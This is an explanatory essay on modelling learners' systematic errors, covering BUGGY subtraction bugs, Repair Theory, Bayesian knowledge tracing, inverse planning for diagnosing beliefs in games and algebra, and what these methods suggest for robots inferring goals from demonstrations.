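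### Wrong rules in arithmetic

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who followed a faulty rule for addition. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. For much of a school year, his teacher thought he did arithmetic at random. When a word problem required him to add 2,975 miles and 1,828 miles, he added the right numbers but got 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

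Brown and Burton published BUGGY, a formal model of pupils' systematic errors, in 1978. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) explains how it works. The researchers write the correct procedure as a program and then make one or more small changes to it, called "bugs", such as deleting a rule. A pupil who has those bugs and makes no slips gives the same answers as the altered program, digit for digit. Slips, such as writing 7 − 3 = 5, are the unsystematic errors that no bug reproduces.

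One bug, Always-Borrow-Left, makes a pupil borrow from the leftmost column in subtraction instead of the next column to the left. To work out 365 − 109, she needs to borrow a ten, because she can't take 9 from 5. She correctly turns the 5 into 15 and writes 6 in the ones column. But she then reduces the 3 in the hundreds column to 2, when she should have reduced the 6 in the tens column to 5. She subtracts 0 from 6 and 1 from 2, and gets 166 instead of 256.

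A pupil who knows the procedure could also reach 166 by carelessly crossing out the wrong digit. Suppose 1.6% of pupils have the bug, its share in VanLehn's sample of 375 pupils with bugs, and the other pupils make this slip on 1% of their attempts at such a problem. After one answer of 166, the bug is then only about 1.6 times as likely as the slip. If the pupil makes the same error on a second problem, the odds rise to about 160 to 1 in favor of the bug.

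The choice of problems matters as much as how many there are. In 65 − 19, the leftmost column is also the next column, so a pupil with the bug gets the right answer, 46. A test with only two-column problems would never reveal the bug.

Researchers used a program called Debuggy to search the work of thousands of pupils for bugs automatically, and found 76 different bugs in subtraction alone. But *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs of this kind failed to diagnose about half the children whose work they analysed. Subtraction is a small, well-studied skill, so a catalogue of the wrong plans people follow in a kitchen would probably have larger gaps.

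### Why bugs come and go

Bugs also turned out to be less stable than the comparison with computer programs suggests. A pupil could have one bug at the start of a test and another by the end, without any teaching in between. Brown and VanLehn proposed Repair Theory in 1980 to explain this. In their account, the pupil's procedure has a gap, and when she reaches it she gets stuck and improvises a way to continue.

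VanLehn traces Always-Borrow-Left to the textbooks his pupils used, which introduced borrowing using only two-column problems. A pupil may learn from these examples to borrow from the column that is both leftmost and next to the current one. In 365 − 109, no column is both, so she has to improvise. VanLehn describes three common ways pupils do this.

| What the pupil does when stuck | Answer to 365 − 109 |
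|---|---|
| Ignores "leftmost" and borrows from the next column | 256 (correct) |
| Ignores "next" and borrows from the leftmost column | 166 |
| Skips the step and reduces neither column | 266 |

One pupil did all three on a single test, skipping the step on three problems, borrowing correctly on two and borrowing from the leftmost column on seven. The pupil also made ordinary slips on four problems. The theory had predicted this mixture, which makes the example more convincing than an explanation invented afterwards, though it is still only one pupil's test.

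The gap in this pupil's procedure stayed the same even though the errors changed. A learner built on the assumption that a misconception always produces the same error would miss that gap. It might treat the changing errors as slips, and the two correct answers as evidence that the pupil knew how to borrow.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Many tutoring programs don't try to identify the wrong rule. They estimate whether the pupil knows a skill, using the method that Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced. *Bayesian knowledge tracing* has four parameters for each skill:

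- $P(L_1)$, the probability that the pupil knows the skill at the start
- $T$, the probability that she learns it at each practice opportunity, if she didn't know it before
- $S$, the slip rate, which is the probability of a wrong answer from someone who knows the skill
- $G$, the guess rate, which is the probability of a right answer from someone who doesn't

After each answer, the program updates its current estimate, $P(L)$, with Bayes' rule:

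$$P(L \mid \text{right}) = \frac{P(L)(1-S)}{P(L)(1-S) + (1-P(L))\,G}$$

$$P(L \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{P(L)\,S}{P(L)\,S + (1-P(L))(1-G)}$$

It then allows for the chance that she learned something from the attempt:

$$P(L_{\text{next}}) = P(L \mid \text{answer}) + \big(1-P(L \mid \text{answer})\big)\,T$$

Suppose the program is 90% sure that a pupil can borrow in subtraction, with a slip rate of 5%, a guess rate of 30% and a learning rate of 10%. If she gets a problem wrong, the probability that she knows the skill falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.07), or 39%, and the learning step then raises it to 45%. The 39% is also the probability that the wrong answer was a slip. For a beginner with a 36% chance of knowing the skill, the same wrong answer would have a 4% chance of being a slip.

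This is a two-level error model with most of the detail removed. It puts every way of not knowing a skill into one state, so 166 and 266 count equally as "wrong". The parameters also cover more than their names suggest. Beck and Chang (2007) point out in *Identifiability* that the guess rate includes right answers from partial knowledge or from a weaker version of the correct rule, so a pupil with Always-Borrow-Left who correctly works out 65 − 19 counts as guessing.

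### Similar scores from different knowledge

Beck and Chang also argue that the model can fit pupils' performance well and still be wrong about what the pupils know. They give three sets of parameters that predict the same average score at every practice opportunity. All three have a slip rate of 5% and a learning rate of 10%. The last two columns of the table show what each set predicts for an individual pupil's second answer, calculated with the update equations.

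| Knows the skill at the start | Guess rate | First answer right | Second right, if the first was right | Second right, if the first was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0% | 53% | 95% | 15% |
| 36% | 30% | 53% | 74% | 39% |
| 1% | 53% | 53% | 58% | 57% |

The average scores agree because the expected share of right answers at opportunity $n$ is

$$1-S-(1-S-G)\,(1-P(L_1))\,(1-T)^{\,n-1}$$

The guess rate and the initial knowledge affect this only through the product $(1-S-G)(1-P(L_1))$, so a higher guess rate can offset lower initial knowledge. Beck and Chang conclude that even large amounts of performance data can't determine the parameters without prior beliefs about learning. Planners and rewards present a similar problem, since different combinations produce the same behaviour.

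But the last two columns show that the ambiguity disappears if the researcher keeps each pupil's answers in order. With no guessing, a right answer proves that the pupil knows the skill, so she should nearly always get the next problem right too. With a guess rate of 53%, her first answer barely helps predict her second. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) argue more generally in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* that a full set of answer sequences determines the parameters under mild conditions, and that what Beck and Chang found was not an identifiability problem.

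Real data can still leave the model's parameters poorly determined. Beck and Chang fitted the model to 360 children's use of the Reading Tutor, a program that listens to children read aloud, and treated each of 3,532 words as a skill. They compared a standard fit with one that started from prior beliefs about plausible parameter values. The two fits predicted the training data equally well. On new children, the one with priors was slightly better, at 0.620 against 0.614 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But for three words chosen at random from different parts of the frequency range, the fit with priors implied that a child would need 15 to 24 encounters to master each one, while the standard fit implied between 302 and 22,313.

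Children should start out knowing common words better than rare ones. Word frequency, which the researchers hadn't used in fitting the model, explained 16% of the variation in the estimates of initial knowledge from the fit with priors, compared with 1% for the standard fit. Sixteen per cent is modest, but this check is more useful than the 0.006 gain in prediction because it tests the part of the model that nobody can observe.

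Other researchers restrict the parameters directly. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* derives limits on them by requiring the model to behave reasonably, and *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles* (Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, 2024) takes a similar approach. One obvious limit is that someone who knows a skill must be more likely to answer correctly than someone who doesn't, because otherwise a right answer could count as evidence that the student doesn't know the skill.

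### Slip rates that depend on context

A fixed slip rate ignores the circumstances of each answer, even though slips cluster in particular places and conditions, as Reason and others found in workplaces. In 2008, Ryan Baker, Albert Corbett and Vincent Aleven replaced the fixed rate with a separate estimate for each answer. They first used the pupil's next two answers on the same skill to estimate how likely a wrong answer was to have been a slip. They then trained a model to predict those estimates from what the software could observe at the time, such as how quickly the pupil had answered.

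Hindsight can greatly change the estimated chance that an error was a slip. The wrong answer in the worked example had a 39% chance of being a slip. If the pupil gets the next two problems right, that rises to about 75%, and if she gets both wrong, it falls to about 0.4%. The calculation uses the same fixed slip, guess and learning rates, so if those are wrong, the hindsight judgements will be wrong too, and the trained model will learn from them.

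### Inferring beliefs from a series of actions

Knowledge tracing needs answers that can each be marked right or wrong, but in a game or a virtual laboratory, an action may be neither on its own. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths therefore used a method close to reward inference in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions* (2012). They assumed they knew the learner's goal and inferred what she believed her actions would do, as Reddy and colleagues later did in the first stage of their method. They used a Boltzmann model to account for actions that didn't fit her beliefs.

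In a test of the model, 25 people learned to steer a spaceship with unfamiliar buttons. In six phases, each person entered a series of button presses (a flight plan) to take the ship to a given place, and reported what they thought each button did. The model's most probable set of beliefs matched the person's stated beliefs for 73% of the flight plans. When a plan was ambiguous to a human observer, the model tended to divide its probability about equally between the beliefs that fitted.

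The researchers also applied the model to 127 pupils playing a biology game, in which a microbe needs the right numbers of mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive. The model inferred which numbers each pupil thought were best, and these numbers predicted the pupil's score on a later test. This is weaker evidence than the spaceship experiment, because nobody asked the pupils what numbers they had in mind.

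Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, reports that the method inferred people's stated beliefs about as accurately as human observers did, so some of the missing 27% may reflect plans that contained too little information. The dissertation also describes a way to choose tasks that reveal more. In a game about learning concepts, the best designs gave up to twice as much information about the player as a design chosen without that technique.

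### Algebra one step at a time

In *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning*, Rafferty and Griffiths (2014) extended the approach to pupils' written solutions. The software reads each line of working and infers what kind of understanding would make those steps likely. It doesn't require the steps to be correct or in a fixed order. In *Interpreting freeform equation solving*, Rafferty and Griffiths (2015) compared this free format with a more structured interface and reported that the algorithm's confidence was about the same with either.

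*Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, by Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, describes software that separates three sources of error. For each person, it estimates their use of four wrong rules, or "mal-rules", their probability of getting a calculation right, and how efficiently they choose steps. The $\beta$ parameter of a Boltzmann model measures this efficiency.

Rafferty and colleagues give examples of the first two. Someone who turns 1 + 3x into 4x, or 3(2 + 5x) into 6 + 5x, has applied a mal-rule. Someone who adds 5.9x and 3.2x and gets 8.1x has made an arithmetic error. They also call it an arithmetic error when someone turns −3 + 5 into −2, but a person who misunderstands negative numbers could do this every time. The arithmetic category therefore probably includes some misconceptions as well as slips.

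Three of the four mal-rules have a probability instead of being either present or absent. The model can therefore represent someone who only sometimes forgets to change a term's sign when moving it across the equation, which Debuggy's fixed bugs would describe poorly. But a person who makes this error 10% of the time may be slipping, and the probability alone doesn't show whether she has the wrong rule.

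To test whether the diagnosis was useful, Rafferty and colleagues recruited 200 adults online, and 164 completed the study. Each solved 24 equations, received about an hour of teaching and practice, and later solved another 24. The software taught people in one group their weakest skill according to the model, and gave people in the other group one of the five available lessons at random. Average scores rose from 12.4 to 16.6, but the targeted group didn't improve reliably more than the random group.

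Targeting could make little difference to people who had mastered every skill or none. Among the 51% with some skills above the researchers' threshold and some below it, the targeted group gained 5.3 points and the random group 3.0. The researchers looked at this subgroup after finding no overall effect, and the difference was no longer statistically significant with a slightly stricter threshold. The study also didn't check the diagnoses against an independent account of what each person misunderstood. The gains alone don't establish whether the diagnoses were accurate, because a rough diagnosis could still have led to a useful lesson, or an accurate one to a poor lesson.

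Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths later applied the method to fractions in *Modeling students' fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning*. They start from the finding that a limited number of mal-rules explain many errors. Some mal-rules describe wrong strategies and others describe faulty execution, so an error can take a predictable form even when the strategy is sound.

### Recent classifications of pupils' strategies

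*Strategy Profiles in Solving Algebra Word Problems* (2026) sorts Chinese pupils by how they turn sentences into equations. Many people translate "there are six times as many students as professors" as 6S = P, following the order of the words, when the correct equation is S = 6P. A pupil who always translates word by word will get problems right when the word order matches the equation and wrong when it doesn't, which distinguishes her from a pupil who guesses.

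The classification identified 35% of seventh-grade pupils and 20% of eighth-grade pupils as random guessers on these problems. It also found a mixed group who fitted no single strategy and may have varied their approach from problem to problem, as VanLehn's subtraction pupil did. Random guessers differ from careless pupils because they have no sound plan to depart from.

*Uncovering Latent Cognitive, Metacognitive, and Neural Bases of Problem-Solving Deficits in Children* (2026) models how children choose a strategy for simple sums separately from how efficiently they carry it out. The model uses response times as well as accuracy to infer whether a child counted, remembered the answer or split a number into easier parts. This is close to a two-level model, but all three strategies are sound, so the study doesn't test whether the model can detect a mistaken one.

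### From exercises to demonstrations

Robot researchers could collect wrong plans the way Brown and Burton's successors collected subtraction bugs. They would give many people the same known task and record the wrong plans that recur. The frequencies of those plans would supply the probabilities that a two-level model needs to infer a new person's goals. This would work best for tasks that many people learn in the same way, such as operating a particular robot controller.

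Arithmetic is an unusually easy subject for such a catalogue. VanLehn chose it partly because most pupils treat it as moving symbols around, so he could model the skill without modelling everything else they knew. By contrast, someone making tea relies on beliefs about kettles, cupboards and the other people in the house, any of which could be wrong.

Tutoring software also usually has more attempts to work from than a robot does. A pupil may practise borrowing dozens of times, and the software can follow an ambiguous two-column problem with a three-column one. A robot often has only one to three demonstrations, in situations the demonstrator chose. If the person is willing, it could sometimes create a better test, for example by asking them to repeat the task with the objects moved.

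Knowledge of the goal is harder to replace. The software can mark 166 wrong because it set the problem, 365 − 109. If it had to infer the problem from the answer, it could not tell a buggy attempt at 365 − 109 from a correct answer to 275 − 109, which is also 166. Written working would help, just as the boy's scratch paper would have shown his teacher that he had chosen the right sum.

The assumed goal can be wrong even in a classroom. The algebra software assumes that people want to solve each equation in as few steps as possible. It gives a low $\beta$ both to people who give up early and to people whose way of solving equations the model can't represent. Rafferty and colleagues therefore didn't use $\beta$ to choose a lesson, since a person who has stopped trying may need encouragement more than another explanation of algebra.
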